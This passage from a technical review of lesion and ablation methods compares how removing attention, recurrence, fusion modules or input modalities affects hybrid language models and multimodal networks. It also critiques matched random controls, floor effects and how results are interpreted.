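| Variant | Perplexity | Active parameters | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hybrid | 240 | 217 million | 19.3–20.5 hours |
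| Without attention | 239 | 203 million | 19.3–20.5 hours |
| Without the recurrent branch | 315 | 177 million | 4.3 hours |
| Hybrid with an ordinary feed-forward layer | 231 | 171 million | 19.3–20.5 hours |
| Ordinary transformer | 263 | 117 million | 0.6 hours |

At first sight, recurrence contributed nearly everything to the model's performance and attention contributed nothing. Removing the recurrent branch raised the loss from 5.480 to 5.753, while removing attention lowered it to 5.476.

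The large loss without recurrence still holds as a result for this implementation, with equal steps and equal data. Size alone is a poor explanation for it, because two smaller models did better than the one without recurrence, which had 177 million active parameters. These were the ordinary transformer and the hybrid with an ordinary feed-forward layer, which had 171 million.

But the ordinary transformer also undermines the broader conclusion that a language model of this size needs recurrence. It has no recurrence, yet its perplexity was 52 points better than that of the variant without the recurrent branch. The compressed attention and the experts may have worked badly together without that branch. Compared with the full hybrid, perplexity was 75 points worse in the variant without the recurrent branch and 23 points worse in the ordinary transformer.

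A difference of one point of perplexity between two single runs could easily come from randomness in training, so it cannot show that attention was harmful or even useless. The test texts were also only 512 tokens long, and attention may help more with longer texts, where a recurrent state of fixed size has to retain information over a greater distance.

The comparison would also look different with equal training time. The ordinary transformer could have trained for more than thirty times as many steps in the time the full hybrid took. The long training times are partly due to a custom recurrent branch that nobody had optimised for speed, so they may not hold with better software. Still, anyone with a fixed amount of computer time would have reason to choose the transformer.

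The expert networks appear to have been a poor choice here, since replacing them with an ordinary feed-forward layer lowered perplexity from 240 to 231. Koutsiaris trained both variants for another 3,000 steps, and the ordinary layer stayed ahead. This makes it less likely that the result depends on when training stopped, but each variant was run only once.

Another weakness is that Koutsiaris took the validation text from the same two data files as the training text and could not rule out overlap. This makes the absolute perplexities less trustworthy than the order of the variants, since all five went through the same procedure. The findings are, as Koutsiaris says, only hypotheses about this implementation. A good next test would be to run each variant several times, with the variant without recurrence widened to match the full hybrid.

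### Random lesions as a control

Removing almost any part of a trained network may reduce its performance. To show that a particular part matters for a particular task, a researcher needs to know how much an equally large lesion elsewhere would reduce performance on that task. In a matched random control, the researcher lesions randomly chosen parts, equal in number or size to the targeted ones, and compares the two drops in task performance.

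*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) uses such controls to find small groups of attention heads that carry out a task. An attention head is one of the parallel attention operations in a transformer layer. Xu sets the outputs of the chosen heads to zero, then does the same to an equal number of other heads in each of those layers. Matching the layers matters because some layers affect a network's output much more than others. Xu also disables every head in those layers to show how large the effect can get.

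In one experiment, a small language model had to recall a secret code word from earlier in a text. Four heads in its first layer appeared to do this.

| Lesion in the first layer | Code words recalled | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.71 |
| The four chosen heads | 15.1% | 1.82 |
| Four other heads | 84.7% | 1.80 |
| All 16 heads | 12.9% | 3.96 |

Removing the four other heads worsened the network's predictions of ordinary text by almost as much as removing the chosen heads did, but it did not reduce recall. This is much stronger evidence than the fall to 15.1% alone, because it rules out the possibility that removing any four heads from that layer would have had the same effect. The test on ordinary text also shows that the chosen heads matter far more for recall than for language in general.

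Lesioning the four chosen heads only one at a time would have understated their combined effect. The separate drops were 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 percentage points, about 37 in total, while removing all four together caused a drop of 69 points.

A larger model had to complete repeated patterns, predicting B after A if B had followed A earlier in the text. Disabling six chosen heads lowered its accuracy from 16.1% to 0.85%, but disabling random heads in the same layers as a control lowered it to 10.6%. More than a third of the drop could therefore have come from disabling heads in those layers, regardless of which ones.

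That comparison rests on a single random draw, which can be badly misleading. Xu found this with Pythia 1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. The intact model completed 4.05% of the patterns. Disabling 11 chosen heads reduced this to zero, but disabling 11 random heads raised it to 36.05%.

Xu then drew eight more random sets, which averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. A researcher who drew only one random set might have concluded that damaging these layers greatly improves the model (from the first set) or that damaging the chosen heads is little worse than random damage (from the worst of the later sets). Xu looked for the cause of the jump to 36.05% but could not identify a consistent mechanism.

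The problem was much smaller in another model, OLMo 1B, where the eight extra draws scored between 0.75% and 1.95%, compared with 1.00% for the intact model. Xu recommends at least five draws when the control has a large effect or one in an unexpected direction, and considers a single draw adequate when the effect is small. This rule is risky because researchers can't tell from a single draw whether it is typical. A draw for Pythia 1B could have scored near 4% by luck, and a researcher following the rule would not have run any more.

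Test-time lesions take little compute, so there is seldom a good reason to stop at one random set. With 19 random sets, the researcher can also use a simple test. If the targeted set were no different from the others, it would have a 1 in 20 (.05) chance of doing the most damage. With nine random sets, the smallest possible p-value is .10, however much the targeted lesion lowers performance.

Retrained lesions can also have random controls, but each draw requires another training run. For a deleted encoder, an alternative that needs fewer training runs is to keep the encoder and shrink the rest of the network by the same number of parameters. If the two smaller networks do equally badly, the loss of capacity may explain the drop in performance.

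### Scores with little room to fall

The intact Pythia 1B got only 4.05% of the patterns right, so no lesion could lower its score by more than 4.05 percentage points. OLMo 1B completed 20 of 2,000 patterns. Disabling its chosen heads reduced this to one, a 95% fall but a difference of only 19 answers. These are floor effects, in which scores are so near the bottom of the scale that further damage cannot show.

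The lowest score that lesions can produce is sometimes higher than chance. Xu's recall task had 512 possible code words, so guessing would succeed about 0.2% of the time, but the small model still recalled 12.9% of them after losing every head in its first layer. A lesion in that layer that reduces recall to 15.1% has therefore done almost all the damage that lesions there can do.

Floor effects also make it hard to compare a lesion's effect across modalities. On the test clips in the emotion study, replacing the LSTM lowered the SFT's score by .31 with words and by .04 with the face. With the face alone, the full model scored only .09, so its score had little room to fall. (A CCC can go below zero, but a network that has merely lost its information will tend towards zero.) The drops therefore don't show that recurrence matters almost eight times as much for words. Dividing each drop by the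 full score gives a smaller contrast, 91% for words and 44% for the face, but the face score is so low that a small change in either network would greatly alter the face percentage.

Researchers can avoid some of this by choosing a task on which the full model does well but not perfectly, since a score near the ceiling can hide damage too. A finer measure than the number of right answers also helps. Xu also recorded the score that the model gave to the correct token, which can fall even when the model was already getting the answer wrong. Estimating the floor directly helps as well, for instance by scoring the network's predictions for one clip against the ratings of another.

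### Checking that the lesioned network learned

B2-Trans scores at the floor in every condition, so its score alone cannot explain why removing the LSTM hurt performance so much, but the small spread of its scores may help explain it.

If a network's predictions move as much as the ratings but at the wrong times, some clips will score well above zero and others well below, so the average may be close to zero but the spread will be large. B1-LSTM shows this pattern with the voice alone, with a mean of .09 and a standard deviation of .33. The standard deviation for B2-Trans on the same input was only .03, which fits predictions that barely move.

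Suppose a clip's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the predictions have the right mean and follow the ratings perfectly, but with a standard deviation of only 0.015. The CCC is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.015 \times 0.3}{0.015^2 + 0.3^2} \approx .10$$

If the predictions barely vary, the score is only .10 even with perfect timing. With ordinary timing errors, the scores would cluster around zero, much as those of B2-Trans did.

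A network could end up like this in at least three ways. One is by losing information about order. The paper's equations include no positional encoding, the code for position. If the encoder really had none, B2-Trans could use the content of every window but not the order of the windows. With words as its only input, it would also have to give the same rating to each of the five seconds that share a repeated word vector.

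Lost order seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Someone who read a transcript's five-second pieces in random order could still tell whether it was about a funeral or a prize. B2-Trans had the same words, so losing the order should have lowered its score, but not almost to zero.

Another possibility is that training failed. The learning rate may have suited the SFT but not a six-block transformer with a linear layer on top, or training may have stopped too early.

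A third possibility is that training worked but each window held only weak evidence. A network trained to minimise squared error makes cautious predictions when its evidence is poor, because staying near the average is safer than making large mistakes. If its best predictions have a correlation of $\rho$ with the ratings, their standard deviation will be only $\rho$ times that of the ratings, and the CCC will be

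$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\rho^2}{1+\rho^2}$$

With a correlation of .13 this gives .03, the same score B2-Trans got with words. In that case the network would have learned all it could, and the LSTM's ability to accumulate weak evidence over many windows would be a real advantage.

A few simple checks could help separate these explanations. Plotting the predictions would show whether they were nearly flat. The researchers could then train B2-Trans on five clips to see whether it can memorise them. It should manage this even without positional encoding, because the windows contain different words, faces and sounds. If it cannot, something is wrong with the training. If it can, they could train it on the full training set at several learning rates, with and without positional encoding. A large gain from positional encoding would point to lost order. If the score stayed near zero under every setting,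 weak evidence within each window would be the more likely explanation, and an LSTM that resets at every window should do just as badly.

Released code can answer some of these questions without any new training. Wu and colleagues linked to theirs in their conference slides. A reader can check whether the program adds a positional encoding to the encoder's input before the first attention layer. The original transformer includes this step, so the program may have done it even though the paper's equations leave it out. If so, B2-Trans did have information about order, and its failure needs another explanation. The training script should also give the loss function, the learning rate and the stopping rule.

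The published table gives scores for the validation and test clips but not for the 114 training clips, where a score for each lesioned variant would have been very useful. If B2-Trans scored near zero on its training clips, it never learned the task, whereas a high score would mean that it learned those clips but failed to generalise to new speakers.

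## Removing attention or recurrence

B2-Trans may have failed only because its training settings did not suit it. A lesioned variant is easier to interpret if the researcher has tuned it as carefully as the full model. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) did this on a large scale in *LSTM*, using eight variants of the standard LSTM layer, each with a single change. Six lacked one part, one tied the input and forget gates together, and one had extra connections between the gates.

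They tested all nine designs on three tasks: identifying speech sounds, reading handwriting from pen movements, and predicting the next notes of Bach chorales. For each design and task, they trained 200 networks with randomly chosen learning rates, layer sizes and other settings. The 5,400 runs took about 15 years of processor time. They kept the 20 networks from each group of 200 that did best on validation data, and compared their mean test score with that of the standard LSTM's best 20. They used Welch's *t*-test, which does not assume that the two groups have equal variance, and set a stricter significance threshold to account for eight comparisons.

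Removing the forget gate made performance significantly worse on all three tasks (speech, handwriting and music). Without it, $f_t$ is always 1, so old content never fades from the memory. Removing the output activation function, the tanh that bounds the layer's output, also hurt performance on all three. Removing the input gate, the output gate or the input activation function hurt performance on speech and handwriting but had no significant effect on music. No variant significantly outperformed the standard LSTM.

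The learning rate alone accounted for more than two thirds of the variance in test performance, which justified tuning each design separately.

Removing one part at a time also doesn't show whether the layer would still work with several parts removed at once. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) pointed out that Greff and colleagues never tried an LSTM with only a forget gate, and found that such layers depend heavily on the starting values of their gate biases.

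### Linear attention and state-space layers

An LSTM has to finish one step before it can start the next, because its gates depend on its previous output, so training on long texts is slow. Softmax attention, the kind in the emotion networks, can process all the steps of a training text at once, but it has to store a key and a value for every earlier token in a KV cache, which grows with the text. Linear attention and state-space layers are newer forms of recurrence that avoid both problems.

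Softmax attention weights an earlier token $i$ by the exponential of the match between the current query $q_t$ and that token's key $k_i$. Linear attention replaces the exponential with a simpler product, $\phi(q_t)^{\top}\phi(k_i)$, where $\phi$ is a function that turns a vector into one with no negative entries. Since $\phi(q_t)$ is the same for every earlier token, the network can sum over the tokens first and bring in the query afterwards:

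$$o_t = \frac{\phi(q_t)^{\top} S_t}{\phi(q_t)^{\top} z_t}, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)\,v_t^{\top}, \qquad z_t = z_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)$$

The matrix $S_t$ is a recurrent memory that stays the same size however long the text is. Each token adds its value $v_t$ under its key. When many keys overlap, a query retrieves a mixture of values.

A state-space layer has a similar update:

$$s_t = A_t\,s_{t-1} + B_t\,x_t$$

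Here $x_t$ is the input and $s_t$ is the state. The layer's output is a weighted combination of the two. $A_t$ acts as a forget gate and $B_t$ as an input gate. In Mamba, a widely used version, both depend on the current input but not on the previous output, so the layer can process a training text in parallel.

Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent layer, reduces the mixing of values by erasing before it writes. With its gates fully open and a key of length 1, the update is

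$$S_t = (I - k_t k_t^{\top})\,S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}$$

Reading the memory with the same key returns exactly the new value, $k_t^{\top}S_t = v_t^{\top}$, whereas plain linear attention would return the new value plus whatever the memory already held for that key. Learned gates control how much the layer erases and how fast the rest of the memory fades.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Olmo Hybrid* that one attention layer in a model with seven billion parameters needs 512 mebibytes to store about 32,000 tokens, while a Gated DeltaNet layer, which is recurrent, needs 1.05 mebibytes. But the recurrent layer's state has a fixed size, so it cannot keep every detail. A hybrid language model therefore combines the two, using attention for exact access to earlier text and recurrence for a running summary that takes little memory.

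### A hybrid that ignored its linear attention

Training a large hybrid from scratch is expensive, so engineers sometimes convert an existing transformer into one. In *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025) examined LoLCATs, a leading conversion method that replaces each attention layer with two parallel paths. One applies softmax attention to a sliding window of the most recent tokens (64 in this study), and the other applies linear attention to all older tokens.

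The conversion first trains $\phi$ so that the new layers imitate the output of the original attention, then fine-tunes the model by training small matrices added to its attention weights. In their own conversions, Benfeghoul and colleagues fixed each path's weight at one half, so training could not reduce the linear path's weight.

They then disabled the paths in the finished models by setting their outputs to zero. The scores are average accuracies, in per cent, on six multiple-choice benchmarks.

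| Active attention | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 68.3 | 71.3 | 73.0 |
| Window and linear | 65.5 | 67.6 | 71.1 |
| Window only | 65.6 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Linear only | 34.8 | 33.5 | 34.0 |
| First eight tokens only | 35.2 | 34.9 | – |
| None | 34.4 | 34.2 | 33.9 |

The converted Mistral did just as well without the linear path, and the linear path alone did hardly better than no attention at all. The model's score of 65.5 is therefore not evidence that linear attention had replaced most of the original attention with little loss in performance. The Llama3.1 model shows the same pattern. LoLCATs' developers trained and released that model themselves, so an error in Benfeghoul and colleagues' reimplementation cannot explain the result.

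Guessing would score about 33 on these benchmarks, so the last three rows are all at chance level and cannot be used to rank the paths that produced them. Comparing the second and third rows is more informative, because those scores could have fallen much further before reaching chance.

However, the linear path had few chances to help on these benchmarks, because it receives only tokens that have left the 64-token window and many of the questions are short. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun in a short passage refers to, the converted Mistral scored 68.35 both with and without the path.

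HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, was an exception for Llama3-8B. Removing the linear path lowered accuracy from 71.6 to 65.1, which accounts for about three quarters of the fall in the model's average. HellaSwag passages are often longer than the window, which may explain the drop. But the same lesion lowered Mistral's HellaSwag accuracy by less than one point, so longer inputs do not guarantee that a model will use its linear path.

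Benfeghoul and colleagues suspected that the objective in LoLCATs' first training stage can leave $\phi$ poorly trained. This stage trains the combined output of the two paths to match the original attention. The window path already handles the nearest tokens accurately, so the combined output can be nearly right even if $\phi$ is poor.

To test this, they trained $\phi$ in three ways and scored the linear path alone, before any fine-tuning. In Mistral, the combined objective gave 35.4, while training the linear path by itself gave 46.9 when it was trained to match the original attention weights and 47.2 when it was trained to match the original outputs. This is good evidence that the combined objective lowered the score in Mistral. In Llama3-8B, the three scores were 33.9, 34.6 and 38.2, so a better objective helped much less.

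They proposed three remedies. The simplest is to train only the linear path and add the window path afterwards, with no further training. The second, HedgeCATs, also trains the linear path alone first, then briefly fine-tunes both. The third, Scheduled Sliding-window Dropout, randomly switches off the window path during fine-tuning. Its most successful version for Mistral switches that path off 90% of the time in the first pass through the data, 75% in the second and 50% after that.

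| Conversion | Mistral: both paths | Mistral: window only | Llama3: both paths | Llama3: window only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoLCATs | 65.5 | 65.6 | 67.6 | 66.1 |
| Window added afterwards | 66.0 | 61.7 | 67.9 | 61.8 |
| HedgeCATs, one pass | 65.8 | 65.1 | 69.0 | 66.0 |
| Window dropout, five passes | 66.3 | 64.0 | 68.6 | 64.7 |

With every remedy, removing the linear path now lowers the score, and the complete models do slightly better than those from LoLCATs. But the drop can grow by more than the complete model improves. With window dropout, Mistral's score rose by 0.8 points with both paths and fell by 1.5 with the window alone, so most of the increase in the drop came from the model getting worse without the linear path.

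The Llama3 model with the window added afterwards shows that testing a component in isolation can be misleading. Its linear path alone scored 34.6, barely above the 34.2 for no attention, yet adding that path to the window raised accuracy from 61.8 to 67.9. Part of this gain may arise because the model had not been trained to work with only the window's 64 tokens of attention.

### Two hybrids trained from the start

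A converted transformer might make little use of its linear path because it was trained with attention first. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) studied two small models trained with both mechanisms from the start.

In Qwen3.5-0.8B, 18 of the 24 layers use Gated DeltaNet and the other six use full attention. Borobia and colleagues removed layers by replacing them with the identity function, so each removed layer lost its feed-forward network as well as its attention or recurrence.

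Falcon-H1-0.5B has 36 blocks, each with an attention path and a Mamba-2 state-space path side by side. Researchers set the output of one path to zero and left the other path and the feed-forward network running.

The benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge), everyday situations (HellaSwag) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The last column gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

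| Model and lesion | MMLU | GSM8K | ARC | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, intact | .489 | .350 | .742 | .516 | .285 | 7.6 |
| Qwen, no linear layers | .250 | .000 | .261 | .268 | .230 | 268,337 |
| Qwen, no attention layers | .214 | .000 | .227 | .341 | .267 | 625 |
| Falcon, intact | .568 | .400 | .736 | .512 | .223 | 5.6 |
| Falcon, no state-space paths | .224 | .030 | .211 | .265 | .263 | 295 |
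| Falcon, no attention paths | .228 | .000 | .214 | .369 | .227 | 17.7 |

Every lesion reduced accuracy to about chance, except that both models stayed somewhat above chance on HellaSwag without attention. Both models therefore need both mechanisms to work normally, but the scores are too close to chance to show which mechanism matters more.

The lesions differ much more clearly in their effect on perplexity. Falcon's perplexity rose to 53 times its normal value without the state-space paths and to 3.2 times without attention. Qwen's rose about 35,200-fold without the linear layers and 82-fold without attention. Borobia and colleagues concluded that the recurrent pathway contributes most to predicting the next token.

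The Qwen perplexity ratios exaggerate the contrast, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Removing the linear layers raised the loss by 10.5, and removing attention raised it by 4.4. The first lesion was also much larger, removing 18 layers with their feed-forward networks, while the second removed six.

Borobia and colleagues ran matched random controls. Mean accuracy across the benchmarks was almost the same after random and targeted lesions (.199 and .202 respectively for 18 layers, .206 and .210 for six). The loss of accuracy may therefore be unrelated to the type of layer.

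Removing the six attention layers gave a perplexity of 625. Removing six layers at random gave an average of 350 in four of five draws, so a typical random removal did less damage than removing attention. The fifth draw included layer 0, the first layer in the network, and gave a perplexity of 204,370. It raised the mean of the five draws to 41,154, about 66 times the figure for attention, which makes attention look relatively dispensable. Borobia and colleagues reported the outlying draw and urged caution, but still described the 66-fold difference as a sign of redundancy.

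Averaging loss before converting it back to perplexity would give the outlier less influence. The perplexity across the five draws would then be at most about 1,250, twice the figure for attention instead of 66 times.

The random control also differs from the attention lesion in that it can remove layer 0. According to *TinyCeNN-LM* (2026), Qwen's attention layers are 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23, whereas a random draw of six layers from 24 has a one in four chance of including layer 0. A better control would draw only from the linear layers after layer 0 and match the depths of the attention layers as closely as possible.

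Layer 0 also complicates the main result for Qwen, because removing all 18 linear layers always removes layer 0. In the outlying draw, removing six layers including layer 0 did nearly as much damage as removing all 18 (204,370 against 268,337). The apparent dependence on recurrence may largely be a dependence on the first layer, perhaps even on its feed-forward network. Removing the other 17 linear layers while keeping layer 0 would help to settle this.

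People who cite these numbers can easily leave out such details. For example, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, calls Qwen's linear layers "the backbone" because of the 35,000-fold and 82-fold figures.

Falcon provides better evidence that recurrence matters more for next-token prediction, because both of its lesions affect all 36 blocks and leave the feed-forward networks in place. But Borobia and colleagues report no random control for Falcon's perplexity, and the position of the lesioned blocks matters there too. Removing the state-space paths from the first third of the blocks lowered MMLU from .568 to .255, while removing them from the last third lowered it only to .538. Removing attention from the same thirds lowered it to .278 and .553, respectively.

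These results are compatible with those of Benfeghoul and colleagues, because a path can fall out of use during conversion even though models trained from the start come to rely on both. The evidence for disuse is also easier to interpret, because if a model does as well after a lesion as before, the lesion cannot have disrupted the rest of it much, whereas a fall to chance could come from general disruption. Borobia and colleagues' results justify the claim that their two models need both kinds of component in place, but are much weaker evidence of what each one does. Neither study trained a model without the removed component, so neither shows whether a hybrid needs both mechanisms to learn well.

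### Lesions that separate what each path carries

Tasks that require a single ability can show what each path does. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) hid a piece of information in irrelevant text and asked three hybrids to find it. They tested RecurrentGemma with two and nine billion parameters and Jamba-Mini with 51 billion. When they set the output of every attention head to zero, all three models scored 0%. Giving the models the text and question twice, a technique that helps recurrent models recall, made no difference.

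Jamba still retrieved information almost perfectly with about 15% of its attention heads left. Removing all of them lowered its score by about 42 points on MMLU but only 6.6 on GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks.

Michalak and Abreu concluded that retrieval depends exclusively on attention. But they lesioned attention by setting its outputs to zero, which also changes the input to every later recurrent layer. Those layers might have held the information but been unable to use it.

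Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, used a more selective lesion. They ran a model on a context, such as a list of words, and saved its attention cache and recurrent state. They then discarded one of the two before asking a question about the context. Every layer processed the question normally, so the model lost only the information held in the discarded cache or state. Resetting the LSTM's memory at every window would have been a similar lesion in the emotion network.

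Their scores for Qwen3.5-4B, a larger relative of the Qwen model above, show a clear division of labour:

| Task | Both kept | Attention cache only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the value stored under a key | 1.00 | .89 | .00 |
| Recall an item by its place in a list | 1.00 | .98 | .00 |
| Answer in the requested language | .97 | .01 | .70 |
| Keep to a described persona | .69 | .14 | .49 |

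When a model told to answer in French kept only its attention cache, it could identify French as the requested language, but it did so in English. It answered in French when it kept only its recurrent state, but it could not recall any stored values.

Discarding half of a model's memory leaves it in a state that never occurs in normal use, which could itself cause some of the losses. The researchers therefore also combined the attention cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In Qwen3.5-4B, every answer gave the value stored in the first context in the language requested by the second. Both halves came from real contexts, so an empty memory cannot explain this result.

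The pattern for exact recall held in all nine models tested, including one with 48 billion parameters. The pattern for style was less consistent. In Falcon-H1-34B, the attention cache preserved the persona better than the recurrent state did (.33 against .18) but preserved language less well (.25 against .41).

Afendulev and colleagues argue that a drop on general benchmarks like those Borobia and colleagues used cannot be attributed to a particular function, because the benchmarks require several abilities at once. They also found that when they fed in the question as one block, the code for some models silently ignored the restored recurrent state, so the test would have wrongly suggested that recurrence carries no information. They caught this by replacing the restored state with zeros and checking whether the model's output changed. In one model the difference was exactly 0, and feeding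 in the question one token at a time fixed the problem. The same check is worth making whenever a recurrent path appears to have no effect.

### Training without one of the paths

Performance usually drops much less when a model can learn without the component. Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their hybrid model alternated recurrent layers with layers that used attention over a 128-token window. Each of the two lesioned variants replaced one type of layer with the other, so both kept the full depth.

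Perplexity on code was 2.55 for the hybrid, 2.60 with recurrence alone and 3.04 with window attention alone. These differences are much smaller than the 53-fold increase in Falcon, although the models and test texts differ. Most of the damage in a test-time lesion may therefore reflect the organisation a particular network has learned. Koutsiaris likewise found no loss when a small hybrid was trained without attention, though only on short texts.

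Cabannes and colleagues also found the kind of neglect that Benfeghoul and colleagues had found in converted models. Hybrids with a window of 2,048 tokens recalled distant information less well than those with shorter windows. The researchers argue that a long window lets attention solve most of the training examples, so the recurrent layers get little training in retaining information. To counter this, they used a method similar to window dropout, randomly choosing a window of 128 or 2,048 tokens for each batch of training text. Models trained this way performed better on both short and long texts than models trained with a fixed window.

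*Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) reports the same advantage for short windows when models trained on short texts are given longer texts. After further training on long texts, models with larger windows did better.

The main damage from removing attention does not always show up in perplexity. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) disabled the 512 attention heads of the transformer Llama-3.2-1B one at a time and ranked them by how much each lesion reduced recall of stored values. They then replaced all but the top few with state-space heads and trained the new model to imitate the original.

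With recurrent replacements for all the attention heads, the new model achieved 101% of the original's average score on tests of general knowledge and common sense, but only 49% on tasks that depend on finding information in the text. Restoring the ten top-ranked heads raised the second figure to 95% and recall of stored values from 13% to 99%. A few attention heads were thus enough for most of the retrieval, and the recurrent replacements did as well as attention on the other tests.

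The test-time lesions had been a good guide to which heads to keep. After training a hybrid with 20 attention heads, Bick and colleagues also disabled its heads one by one. Eleven of the 20 attention heads were crucial for recall, compared with five of the 492 state-space heads. Retrieval was therefore concentrated in the attention heads, though a few state-space heads also contributed.

In the largest retrained comparison, Merrill and colleagues replaced attention with recurrence in three quarters of a model's layers. They built Olmo Hybrid to match Olmo 3, a transformer with about seven billion parameters, but used Gated DeltaNet where Olmo 3 has sliding-window attention. They trained it on up to six trillion tokens. The hybrid reached Olmo 3's MMLU score with 49% fewer training tokens. On a test of 64,000-token texts, the hybrid scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used the same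 method to extend their context length.

Despite its advantage elsewhere, the hybrid scored lower on code (17.1 against 19.6) and general question answering (66.8 against 68.5) at the end of the main training stage, though it led in both after a further stage on selected data. The models were closely but not exactly matched, since one had 7.0 billion parameters and the other 6.8 billion, and a few training settings differed. The experiment also compares recurrence only with attention over a limited window, because both models kept full attention in the remaining quarter of their layers.

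## Removing a fusion module or an input modality

The language models above took only text as input. In a multimodal network, a researcher can also remove one kind of input, or keep every input and remove the fusion module that combines them. Researchers can use these lesions to answer three questions that papers on multimodal networks often treat as one.

| Question | Lesion |
|---|---|
| Does a modality carry useful information that the others lack? | Retrain the network without it |
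| Does the trained network use the modality? | Blank or shuffle it at test time |
| Does the network combine modalities in a way that adding up separate predictions could not match? | Replace the fusion with something additive |

The answers can differ for the same network. A speaker's voice may carry information that the network never learned to use. Or the network may use both voice and words, but only by making a separate prediction from each and adding the predictions.

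### Retraining without a modality

*PS3* (Raza, Azam and colleagues, 2025) predicts the survival of cancer patients from microscope images of tissue, measurements of gene activity and pathologists' written reports. Its scores are concordance indexes, averaged over six types of cancer. The concordance index is the share of pairs of patients that the network ranks in the right order of risk, so guessing gives .5.

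| Inputs | Score |
|---|---|
| Images, genes and reports | .699 |
| Genes and reports | .687 |
| Images and genes | .653 |
| Images and reports | .644 |
| Genes only | .652 |
| Reports only | .615 |
| Images only | .588 |

Removing the images lowered performance by only .012, although the images alone predicted survival better than chance. This is probably because pathologists write their reports after examining the tissue, so the reports already contain much of what the images show. Removing a modality and retraining the network therefore measures what that modality adds to the others. To find out whether the modality carries any information at all, a researcher needs to train a network on it alone.

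A drop of .012 is also smaller than the full model's standard deviation over five runs, which ranged from .026 to .101 depending on the cancer.

### Shuffling an input at test time

A researcher can test whether a trained network uses a modality by giving it the wrong input for that modality and seeing whether the score falls. *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2025) recommends scoring the network under four conditions: with the correct image and text, with only the image replaced by a random one from another example, with only the text replaced in the same way, and with both replaced. The last condition gives the baseline for a network with no relevant input.

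Some researchers prefer shuffling images between examples to blanking them, because a blank image is unlike anything in training and may affect the network's output unpredictably. But a shuffled image, like any replacement taken from another example, may not match the rest of the input, and this mismatch may itself cause part of the drop in performance.

Madaan and colleagues applied this method to 23 benchmarks of multiple-choice questions about images, using the majority vote of three vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. The models needed the image and the question together on only four of the 23. With a random image, they still scored 26 percentage points above chance on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, and 11 points above chance on MMMU, a set of college-level problems. Several benchmarks designed to prevent guessing from the text could be answered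 from the image without the right question.

Newer models also answer many questions correctly without the image. *MMGist* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on text alone and found accuracies of 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. On *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, removing the image lowered Gemini-3-Flash's score from 45.2% to 20.4%. The size of the drop depends heavily on the test questions, and a small drop may only mean that the questions were easy to answer without the image.

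The answer options can also reveal the correct answer. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) therefore includes a condition that gives the model only the options, without the image or the question. Subtracting the score in this condition from the text-only score shows how much the question contributes.

A model may also answer correctly by using a modality other than the one the question is about. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025), Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite correctly answered 59.2% of questions about the sound in video clips after the researchers replaced the sound with silence. It could often infer from the picture what the clip would sound like.

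### From missing images to severed attention

In an early version of this test, Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (*Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, 2021) compared the influence of images on text with that of text on images. They studied five models trained to fill in hidden words in a caption and to name hidden regions of the matching picture. They removed the picture by replacing every region's features with the dataset average, and the caption by replacing every word with the marker for a hidden word.

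Removing the picture raised the models' loss on hidden words by up to 25%, while removing the caption raised their error on hidden regions by only 1–10%. All the differences were significant at *p* < .05 in paired *t*-tests, even an increase of about 0.5% from removing only the phrase that described the hidden region, so statistical significance was of little use in judging whether an effect mattered.

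The models used pictures to predict words much more than they used words to predict image regions. Frank and colleagues suspected that this was because of the regions' training labels, which came from an automatic object detector. The detector's top label matched the human one in only 38% of the examples they checked. With labels that noisy, a caption that correctly mentions a girl may not help a model predict them, so the model learns to disregard the caption. The asymmetry may therefore come more from the training task than from the architecture.

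The control model, trained on the same captions but without pictures, predicted hidden words better than the multimodal models did once their pictures were removed. Both had only the captions to work from, so part of the 25% increase must come from disrupting networks that had been trained to use pictures.

Recent studies often cut connections inside the model instead of changing the input. In an attention knockout, the researcher adds $-\infty$ to the attention scores between chosen text tokens and the image tokens. The softmax then sets these attention weights to zero and redistributes the weight among the remaining tokens. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) applies this lesion to more and more layers, starting from the input, and also to a sliding window of five layers, which helps locate where image information enters the text.

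Information from the image may still reach the answer by other routes after this lesion. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) stops the answer tokens from attending to the image but keeps everything the model computed earlier, so the question tokens may already carry information from the image. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that a small drop in performance can mean either that the blocked route was unimportant or that another one compensated. Most of its experiments therefore copy internal activations from one input to another and check whether the answer changes to match the first.

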